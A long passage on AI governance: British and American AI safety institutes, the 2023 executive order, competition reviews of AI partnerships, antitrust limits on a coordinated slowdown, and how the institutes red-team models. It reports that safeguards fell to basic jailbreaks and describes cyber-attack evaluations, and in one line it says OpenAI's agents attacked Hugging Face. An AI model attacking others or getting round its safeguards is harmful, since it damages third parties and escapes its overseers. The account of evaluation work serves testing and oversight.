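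By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined as research directors. Hogarth reported that the institute had started testing models from leading companies before release. By May the team had passed 30 and was about to open an office in San Francisco, near those companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

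### The American executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders welcomed their code. An executive order directs the federal government, and the president can issue one only under powers already granted by the Constitution or existing statutes. Biden's order had a much broader purpose than testing. The opening section of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and threats to national security among the dangers of irresponsible AI. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities.

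Two of its instructions dealt directly with testing. Biden told the Commerce Department to have its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write guidelines for evaluating AI systems and for red-teaming the most capable ones. The guidelines would build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use.

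The other instruction was compulsory for companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to use it to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning one powerful enough to pose serious risks to security or public safety. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred million billion billion), more than any publicly known model had used at that point. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

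A company that started a training run above that threshold would have had to tell the government about the run, how it protected the model against theft, who held the weights and how the model had performed in red-team tests. This was closer to a power to compel companies than anything Britain had. But the company would have been reporting on its own tests, and the order gave no federal body the right to obtain and test the model. The reports were to go to the Commerce Department, whose export-control bureau later drafted the detailed rule, and the US institute had no power to demand them.

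### A testing institute inside a standards agency

The order did not mention an AI safety institute. The Commerce Department announced one on 1 November, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in London for the British summit, and placed it inside NIST. Axios reported that the institute would put the Risk Management Framework into practice, expanding on a commitment in the order.

NIST shaped the institute in ways the British science ministry could not have. Founded in 1901, the agency specialises in measurement and writes technical standards that industry mostly adopts by choice. It has no power to regulate AI companies, and its influence rests on its reputation for neutrality among the firms that use its work. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the executive order, became the institute's director in February 2024. In April Paul Christiano, who had sat on the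 British taskforce's advisory board, became its head of AI safety.

Also in February, the Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members, including the leading developers, universities, civil society groups and companies that use AI. Members signed a research agreement with NIST and were to help it develop guidelines for red-teaming, evaluating capabilities, managing risks, securing models and watermarking AI-generated content. Britain had picked about twenty partners to build tests, whereas the American consortium was a broad forum for agreeing how testing should work. Breadth makes industry more likely to use the resulting standards, but it also meant that companies whose models the institute hoped to test took part in discussions about what a good test was.

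The institute published its strategy, *The United States Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute: Vision, Mission, and Strategic Goals*, in May 2024. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practices, and to support the institutions and international cooperation that safety work needs. It also planned to test advanced models before release. The institute reasoned that people would use AI widely only if it was safe, and that safety depended on science that did not yet exist. Like the British institute, it treated this lack of knowledge as the first problem to solve.

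Its first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, followed in July. The draft's seven objectives were for developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, make sure they had dealt with it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and be open about what they did. NIST's draft covered a narrower subject than the G7 code but in more detail, describing steps a company could take to decide what was "appropriate", which the code had left to each company. Like the code, the guidance was voluntary.

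### The August 2024 agreements

At the start of August 2024 the US institute had no public arrangement for access to unreleased models. On 29 August it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as enabling "formal collaboration" on research, testing and evaluation. Under a separate memorandum of understanding with each company, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after public release, and would work with the company on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned, with the UK institute, to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

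The agreements were more specific than the Bletchley statement because they named the company, the government body and the stage at which access would begin. They were still not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The announcement did not define a "major" model or specify how many days before release the institute would get one. Only two companies had signed. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, all American companies that had attended Bletchley, had no such agreement at that point.

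The timing may have helped bring about the agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should make such rules, while Anthropic had concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A working federal arrangement made OpenAI's argument easier to defend, but no evidence shows that OpenAI signed for this reason. The companies' different views of the bill also make it less likely that they shared a single motive. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later.

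### How the two compared in August 2024

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision; part of the science ministry; no statute of its own | Commerce Department's decision, following an executive order; part of NIST; no statute of its own |
| Money | Successor to a £100 million taskforce, with a promise of yearly funding to the end of the decade | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024 |
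| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | A small team of its own, with outside expertise from the consortium |
| Access | Company promises of June and November 2023 | Written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, not legally binding |
| Who receives results | Government first; companies, other countries and the public where the institute thinks it appropriate | The developer, as feedback, with the UK institute as a partner |

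The funding gap was large, but smaller than it looks from these figures. The £100 million was for a taskforce that also had to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI industry, and those duties stayed with the ministry when the institute took over the safety work. The British institute was still clearly ahead in staff and equipment. Most of the companies were under American jurisdiction, although the American institute had no legal power over them, and by August it had clearer written terms than the British one.

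Neither government gave the public a right to see test results. Each institute could publish its findings, but a developer that had voluntarily shared an unreleased model would expect some say over what the testers revealed. The public depended on both the institute and the company choosing to disclose whether a particular model had been tested and what the testers had found.

### Why neither became a regulator

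British ministers had two main reasons for not introducing new AI legislation. First, they thought they did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it effectively. The government said so in the institute's founding paper, and Sunak had asked in his October speech how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Second, they worried about growth. The institute's May 2024 report said that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation" and that the UK had therefore not introduced new legislation. Existing regulators would keep handling AI within their own fields, and the institute would supply them with evidence.

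In the United States, President Biden had less choice. An executive order could not create a regulator with new powers over private companies, because only Congress can grant those powers, and it had passed no general law on advanced AI. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report to the government, and he gave much of the other work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which relies on voluntary standards and guidance.

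The clearest gain from acting without a statute was speed. Hogarth arrived in June 2023, and by early February 2024 his staff had begun testing unreleased models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act did not enter into force until August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A British statute would probably have taken less time, but it could hardly have taken effect before the 2024 models came out.

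The benefit for recruitment is plausible but harder to establish. People left OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the institute, and a research job with unusual access to other companies' models probably attracted them more than an enforcement job would have. But Hogarth's explanation was the public mission, which a regulator could also offer, and regulators hire technical specialists too.

Company cooperation is the strongest argument for a voluntary body. At the launch, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Inflection, and senior executives of Microsoft and Meta, praised the institute in statements that the UK government published. Praise is easy to give and proves little. The models that companies supplied for testing by early 2024 are better evidence, because an unreleased model is a valuable secret that a company might well have kept from a regulator.

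The drawback is clearest when a company is in a hurry. A developer that has finished a model might learn that a rival will launch in a week and offer the institute only three days of testing. The testers can accept this or go without. If they find on the third day that the safeguards are easy to break, they can tell the company and brief ministers, but ministers have no legal power to delay the release. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government hoped that companies would respond to findings by "taking action where governments identify potential risks" and said that it was developing processes for this. The paper set out no consequences for a company that failed to act.

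Relying on goodwill also gives an institute a reason to keep its criticism private or mild, because if it embarrasses a company in public it risks losing access to that company's next model. The arrangement creates this risk, but that does not prove that either institute held anything back. In Britain, press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute raised doubts about access early on, although Hogarth wrote in May 2024 of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release, without naming them.

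### What rested on the executive order

Biden's order was also weak because the next president could cancel it with a signature. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (United States Code note, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed another order telling his advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

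The American reporting duty depended entirely on the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, and without the order, nobody was under instruction to complete it. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could start again. NIST was safe because it exists by statute, and Congress had separately told it, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to work on AI standards and risk management. The US institute depended on the order only in part. The order had not created it by name, and its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were its own agreements, so it did not end when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. But no law required the Commerce Department to keep it, fund it or preserve its purpose, and the department gave it a new name and purpose that June.

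In July 2024 the Senate's commerce committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that would have written the US institute into law, but Congress never passed it. A statute would have let the institute outlast a change of president, because repealing one takes a vote of both houses. A president could still have replaced the director or asked Congress for less money.

Britain's institute had no statutory basis either. Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute, which a Conservative government had founded. The new ministers could have closed it and moved its staff elsewhere in the department without a vote in Parliament.

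## September 2023 to 2026: Competition authorities examine the same companies

While the testing institutes were negotiating for access to models, competition authorities were using their legal powers to examine the same companies. They mainly worried that a few large technology firms would come to control AI. Competition and safety concerns conflicted in 2026, when leading developers proposed slowing down together for safety and critics accused them of forming a cartel.

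### What the authorities feared

Training a foundation model takes specialised chips, large datasets and staff with rare skills. A developer without its own data centres rents computing power from a cloud provider, often Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which also make models. Such a provider could refuse capacity to a rival developer, charge it more or serve it last.

The authorities had a similar worry about the products through which people use AI. Microsoft sells office software, and Google and Apple supply the operating systems of most phones. Each can offer its own assistant to its existing customers, and a start-up may struggle to reach those customers even if its model is better.

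The authorities also worried about deals that work like mergers. A large firm can invest in a developer, supply its computing power, license its technology and hire its staff without buying it. This may affect competition much as a takeover would, but merger law may not apply.

### The British reviews of 2023 and 2024

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing AI foundation models in May 2023 and published its first report that September. It consulted around 70 stakeholders, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The CMA found that AI could bring people and businesses substantial benefits. But it warned that if competition was weak or developers ignored consumer law, the public could face false information and AI-enabled fraud, and in the longer term a handful of firms could entrench their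 power. The market was still young, and the CMA did not find that any company had broken the law.

Seven months later, in April 2024, the CMA was more worried. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a press release. The CMA followed up its first review with an update paper and a technical report, which added new evidence on the market and comments from stakeholders. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* reports that the CMA had counted 90 partnerships and investments involving the largest technology firms. In the CMA's *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association*, Cardell showed a chart of the same few firms at several stages of the supply chain, from chips and data to finished apps.

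The CMA described the three risks it had identified (control of inputs, power over customers, and partnerships) as "interlinked", as they were in Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, held a stake in its profits and built OpenAI's models into its own search engine and office software. A regulator that looked only at cloud contracts, or only at office software, would miss most of these links.

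The CMA planned to use new powers over digital markets, which it gained in January 2025. These powers let it designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for its conduct. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search. The designation covered the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant.

### How the CMA ruled on partnerships

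Under British merger law, the CMA can judge a deal's effect on competition only if the deal meets two conditions. One company must have gained at least "material influence" over another business, and either the target's UK turnover or the companies' combined share of a market must be large enough. Most of the AI partnerships did not meet both conditions.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Outcome | Reason |
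|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Outside merger law | A small investment gave Microsoft no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | A merger, but cleared | Microsoft had in effect acquired a business by hiring its team; Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger law | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
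| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger law | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger law | Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not grown into control |

The Inflection case set the most useful precedent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology, while the company stayed independent. The CMA decided that a team and its know-how can together count as a business, so large firms can no longer assume that hiring a rival's staff will escape merger control in Britain.

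The CMA took fifteen months to conclude that it could not review the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership. The European Commission had reached a similar result in June 2024 under a different test, finding that Microsoft had not gained lasting control. Neither authority decided whether the partnership harmed competition, so neither ruling amounts to approval. The rulings do show that even an authority that can fine a company for withholding a document may find that a new kind of deal falls outside its statute.

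### The American study of cloud investments

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the agency's technologists published the results in January 2025.

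The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covered three partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. FTC staff found that the investors received equity and shares of revenue, and in some cases board seats, consultation rights or exclusive rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, so that money returned to the investor as sales, which the staff called "circular spending".

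The partners also exchanged information. A cloud provider could get technical details of its partner's models, customer revenue figures and, in some deals, the right to have its own engineers work at the developer. These investors had obtained by contract the kind of information that the government institutes had to ask developers to share voluntarily for testing.

The FTC staff identified three consequences to watch. Partnerships could make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costly for a developer to change its cloud provider, and give providers sensitive information that they could use to build competing products. The staff did not conclude that any of this had happened, and their report is not a legal or economic analysis of the partnerships. Its strength is that the staff had read the contracts, but they combined or anonymised confidential details,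 so a reader often cannot tell which terms belong to which deal.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, partly dissented from the report. Three days after its publication he became the FTC's chair.

### The joint statement of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four authorities signed a common position on AI. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, spoke for the European Commission, the CMA, the US Department of Justice and the FTC. They adopted the three risks that the CMA had set out in April and proposed three principles for avoiding them:

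- Fair dealing: firms with market power should not use it to shut out others.
- Interoperability: AI products and the inputs for making them should work with one another where possible.
- Choice: customers should be able to switch products, and creators should have more than one possible buyer for their work. Investments by established firms in newcomers should not be a way round merger control.

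Safety appears in the statement mainly in a warning under interoperability, where the authorities promised to examine closely any claim that making products work together requires sacrificing privacy or security. A developer that refuses to connect its model to a rival's product may have a sound security reason, or may want to keep the rival's customers away. The statement includes no test for telling these motives apart, and the authorities' technical staff might well need help from model testers to do so.

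The authorities did not say which investments would be acceptable, start a joint case or agree to recognise one another's decisions, which "will always remain sovereign and independent". The CMA said in a separate note that the statement did not change its ongoing reviews of the Microsoft and Amazon partnerships. The authorities warned that companies could use algorithms to fix prices, but did not discuss when rival developers may work together on safety, which became the pressing question two years later.

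The G7's competition authorities, which meet separately from the officials behind the Hiroshima Process, also addressed AI in communiqués issued in Tokyo in November 2023 and in Rome in October 2024. Both communiqués came from discussion among the authorities rather than a joint investigation, and warned that established firms could use their control of key inputs to weaken competition in AI. The Rome communiqué repeated many of the concerns raised in July 2024.

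Even authorities with strong powers at home cooperated through non-binding texts, which matters for anyone looking for a model of international governance. Competition law works across borders mainly because each authority can act against a foreign company that does business in its territory. The common statements help the authorities look for the same problems, but they depend on who is in office. By the end of January 2025, three of the four people who signed the July statement had left their posts.

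### Few formal links with the institutes

The joint statement does not mention the testing institutes, although Britain and the United States each had one by then. The formal links it describes are between the competition authorities themselves. Britain's CMA also belongs to a forum with the regulators for communications, data protection and finance, but the UK institute is not a member. JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) describes an advice service that the four regulators opened in April 2024 for businesses with AI and digital products.

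The institute's founding paper allows it to share results with regulators, so it could in principle send the CMA a finding. Neither that paper nor the joint statement requires this or sets up a channel for it. Staff may still talk informally, and a separate agreement could exist.

The EU comes closest to combining the two roles, because the European Commission enforces both competition law and the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. But EU law generally bars Commission officials from using documents obtained in a competition investigation for any other purpose, including enforcing the AI Act.

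Safety institutes and competition authorities could help each other. An institute's tests might show whether a company's security reason for excluding a rival is genuine, and a competition authority knows which companies control the computing power that testers need. The risk is that companies would share less with the institute's testers, as they might if the institute became a regulator.

### Whether safety rules favour large developers

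Safety rules can protect leading companies. Writing safety plans, hiring outside testers and dealing with officials cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Large developers can also influence the rules. As aicentral argued in *The "Safety" Cartel* (2026), a company that helps set the safety threshold for a kind of model has some say over when a competitor's model may pass it.

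Officials who get early access to models mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may come to treat those companies' methods as the normal way to test a model. A smaller developer would then have to copy methods designed for someone else's product. A company can also advertise that a government has examined its model.

This objection is stronger against binding rules than against voluntary testing, because a small developer that skips the institutes' tests can still sell its product. Governments can also limit the burden by size. Biden's executive order, for example, applied its reporting duty only above a very high computing threshold. Publicly funded testing may help a small developer more than a large one, since the large one can pay for its own.

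A harder case arises when a developer limits access to its own model on safety grounds. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing consortium used its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral, membership brought exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than anything publicly available, and an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket argued that this could break American competition law. Giving defenders a head start on attackers is a good reason to restrict such a model, but the restriction also gives member companies an advantage over others that grows the longer it lasts. An independent tester could help by judging how long the danger justifies the restriction.

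### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should slow how fast their models improve so that work on reducing risks could catch up.

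The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on "unchecked" progress, and governments would eventually seek agreement with authoritarian states. Only the first step avoids competition law, because a company can let evaluators in without asking its rivals. Amodei accepted that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" without government support.

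The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, but the companies disagreed about whether they needed a waiver from US competition law, known as antitrust law. Amodei wanted the US government to issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. That would go much further than a waiver for conversations.

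Speaking for himself, Ferguson, by now the FTC's chair, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to protect themselves from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. These critics have a point about motive, since a slowdown would hurt a leader less than a newcomer trying to catch up. But the risks could be real even if the companies' motive is bad, and Ferguson's complaint does not answer the developers' argument that each would lose customers by slowing down alone.

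Others thought existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, who had signed the July 2024 statement for the Justice Department, said legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who then headed the department's antitrust work, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views and notes that much depends on what the companies do together.

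The US government partly caused the uncertainty. In December 2024 the US authorities withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began work on a replacement in early 2026, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still asking lawyers in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover.

### What competition law allows

The main American competition statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

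*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could see a collective slowdown as an agreement to cut output, and that a safety justification would probably not save it. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is the danger.

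David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that an agreement to slow down, if it prevents a catastrophe, increases output over time and is lawful as part of a wider legitimate collaboration. This is plausible if the companies are really collaborating, for example on a joint testing programme, and the delay is no longer than the tests need. The argument is much weaker for a general promise to improve models more slowly.

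Cooperation on safety can also reduce safety. According to the same article, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on common safeguards could similarly reduce safety if they also agreed not to exceed them.

Sharing technical warnings is the safest form of cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans. That description covers warnings about new ways to bypass a model's safeguards, but not release dates.

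### Two developers agree to wait

Suppose two American developers, Alder and Birch, plan to release models in March and April. Tests at both companies show that the models can help write working malware.

If Alder's security team explains the weakness to Birch's, and each company's managers then decide independently to postpone release, neither company faces much legal risk. But if the two chief executives privately promise each other to release nothing before September, paying customers could sue and argue that this was simply an agreement to cut output. If a court agreed, it would not need to consider the malware.

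Alder and Birch would have a stronger defense if the delay were part of a joint project to fix the weakness and ended when the fix worked. They would probably then face the rule of reason and could present their evidence. A plaintiff would ask why each company could not have waited on its own, and they would answer that whichever did so would have lost its customers to the other. A court would find this hard to settle because it depends on what would have happened without the agreement. In Britain and the EU, the companies would have to prove that the agreement brought benefits, that consumers shared in them, and that the restriction was indispensable and left enough competition.

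Suppose an official asks both companies to wait. If the official calls each one separately and each decides for itself, they have still made no promise to each other. If the official brings them together and they settle on September, they have made an agreement, and in the United States the official's invitation does not protect them. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of an unlawful scheme did not give the companies immunity. The official's request would make a federal prosecution unlikely and might help the companies explain their purpose, but it would not stop a private claim for damages.

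A government that wants the delay has better tools. In the United States, section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that act within them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would do. The government used this law during the Covid pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. In Britain, a minister can exempt an agreement from competition law for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as one did for supermarkets in 2020. A legislature could also order each developer to wait, and obeying that order would not be a conspiracy. Amodei has moved in this direction, proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

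The waiver he first asked for would offer less than any of these. Mondaq points out that agency guidance describes how the agency intends to use its discretion but cannot create a new exemption, which takes an act of Congress. Private plaintiffs could still sue, as subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini did on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. To win, they must prove an agreement, and public statements of support on the same day are not enough to prove one if each company remained free to do as it liked. But public statements can still lead to legal action. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against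 a company that had used a call with investors to invite its competitor to stop a price war.

A testing institute could lower the legal risk by acting as the "trusted intermediary" that the UK government had in mind in 2023. Alder and Birch could each report the weakness to the institute, which would warn the other without revealing release plans. If the institute also passed on those plans, it could become the channel for the agreement that the companies were trying to avoid.

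### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The confirmation came a day after the heads of six technology firms signed a voluntary accord on self-policing at the White House, and weeks after the calls for a slowdown. This timing made it easy to take the investigation for a competition case.

The FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies is a consumer protection inquiry, although the agency also enforces competition law. A senior official told ABC News that it concerned "unfair or deceptive acts" and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from the earlier study of cloud partnerships. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic,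 OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had already opened the investigation in the summer, so it was not a response to Amodei's essay.

Unlike either testing institute, the FTC could still use its inquiry to demand a developer's test records. The company would have to answer or fight the demand, and the agency could compare the records with what the company told its customers and treat a false safety claim as deception. But because the law is meant to protect consumers, the agency would have to connect a dangerous model to consumer injury. That is awkward when the victim is another company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

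The FTC was also expected to examine METR, the non-profit tester formerly called ARC Evals, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which relayed a Reuters report. METR learns about unreleased models because developers give it access. If an enforcement agency can obtain its notes, developers may become more careful about what they show it. However, a company that advertises METR's approval has little reason to object when someone checks what METR saw.

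## 2024 to 2026: How the institutes test models and what they found

Testing institutes learn about a model by running it, often during a limited period before release, whereas competition authorities demand documents from the company. The British and American institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024 and described the work in two long reports. By December 2026 the British institute had moved from lists of questions to simulated attacks on whole company networks.

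### The first British results

In April 2024 the UK institute (AISI) tested a group of publicly available language models, and it published headline results in May. The tests covered cyber skills, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and how well the models worked as agents. In some areas a model could give people knowledge with both good and harmful uses, and in others the models struggled. The safeguards failed against even basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round them.

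In June 2024 the institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the US institute, with which it had signed a cooperation agreement in April. In a post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that Anthropic had given the testers only shallow access, since the company would have mentioned anything deeper. This was a guess, but outsiders had little other evidence.

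### A test from access to report

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it under the same name on 22 October 2024. Each ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

The developer first gives testers access to send the model text and receive its answers, much as a paying customer would. Testers may also ask for a version with weaker safeguards or none, because they cannot tell what a model is able to do if it only refuses. Developers frequently supply such versions to the US institute, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

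Then the testers choose the risk areas. For the upgraded Sonnet they chose biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. They included AI development because a model that could do AI research by itself might improve AI systems faster than people could check them. Testers have limited time, so they also have to leave things out. The UK institute tested Sonnet on six of the nine cyber skills it had identified as important for misuse. It did not test the model's ability to trick people into giving access, its ability to develop malicious code, or its knowledge of critical infrastructure.

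Question sets are quick to run and easy to mark. For biology, the US institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection about practical laboratory research. They covered DNA and protein sequences, gene cloning, faulty lab protocols, and figures and tables from scientific papers. LAB-Bench also includes answers from experts with PhD-level training, which the testers used for comparison. The experts could skip questions and the models could not, so the testers scored each skipped question as a random guess. The experts had also used software for two of the five categories, so the testers gave the models a programming tool for those.

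An agent task tests whether a model can do something, not just describe how to do it. The testers' software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with its next action, and the software carries it out on an isolated computer and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps.

Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. A computer can mark these automatically. The UK institute used 47 of them and had developed 32 of those privately, so their answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Experts rated each task by the skill a person would need, from "technical non-expert" through "cybersecurity apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience) to practitioner and expert.

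Both institutes let a model try each cyber task ten times and counted the task as solved if at least one attempt worked. This measure, called Pass@10, can be much higher than the average success rate. If a model has a 20% chance on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The testers justified the measure by arguing that a user can easily see whether an attempt has worked and, if not, try again.

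A model that fails a task alone may succeed with a little human help, which real attackers would provide. British experts therefore worked with the model on three of the harder cyber tasks to find the least help it needed to succeed. They added hints to the instructions, or approved and edited the model's steps. In the later test of OpenAI's o1, specialists from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

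Testers also run the same tasks on earlier models. They compared Sonnet with models including its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the public had already been using for months. If a new model scores about the same as those, its release probably adds little to what an attacker can already do.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release. They published the report on 19 November, four weeks after the release, and warned readers on its first page not to treat the results as a sign that the model is "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts.

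### Inspect

Many of these tests run on Inspect, software that the UK institute wrote and released as open source in April 2024. The institute says the framework supports writing prompts, giving models tools, holding multi-turn conversations and having one model grade another's answers.

To build a test in Inspect, a researcher supplies a set of questions or tasks, instructions for how the model should work on them, and a scoring method. The researcher can then run the same test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name. Before tools like Inspect, each team tended to write its own testing code, and small differences in the code could change the scores.

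When the US institute tested o1, it used agents built with Inspect to run Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges that Stanford researchers had collected. The UK institute has kept adding to Inspect. According to its published list of work, the additions include dozens of ready-made evaluations (November 2024), a toolkit for running agents in isolation (August 2025) and a tool for searching records of what agents did (2026).

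Inspect is one of the institute's most useful contributions to international governance, since a government with a small budget can start from working code. It also makes results easier to compare, but two teams that run the same test can still get different scores if one gives the model more attempts, better tools or a larger budget.

### What the joint tests found

The second joint test covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, but did not test its safeguards, and published their report on 18 December. The cyber results from the two tests, all measured by Pass@10, were as follows.

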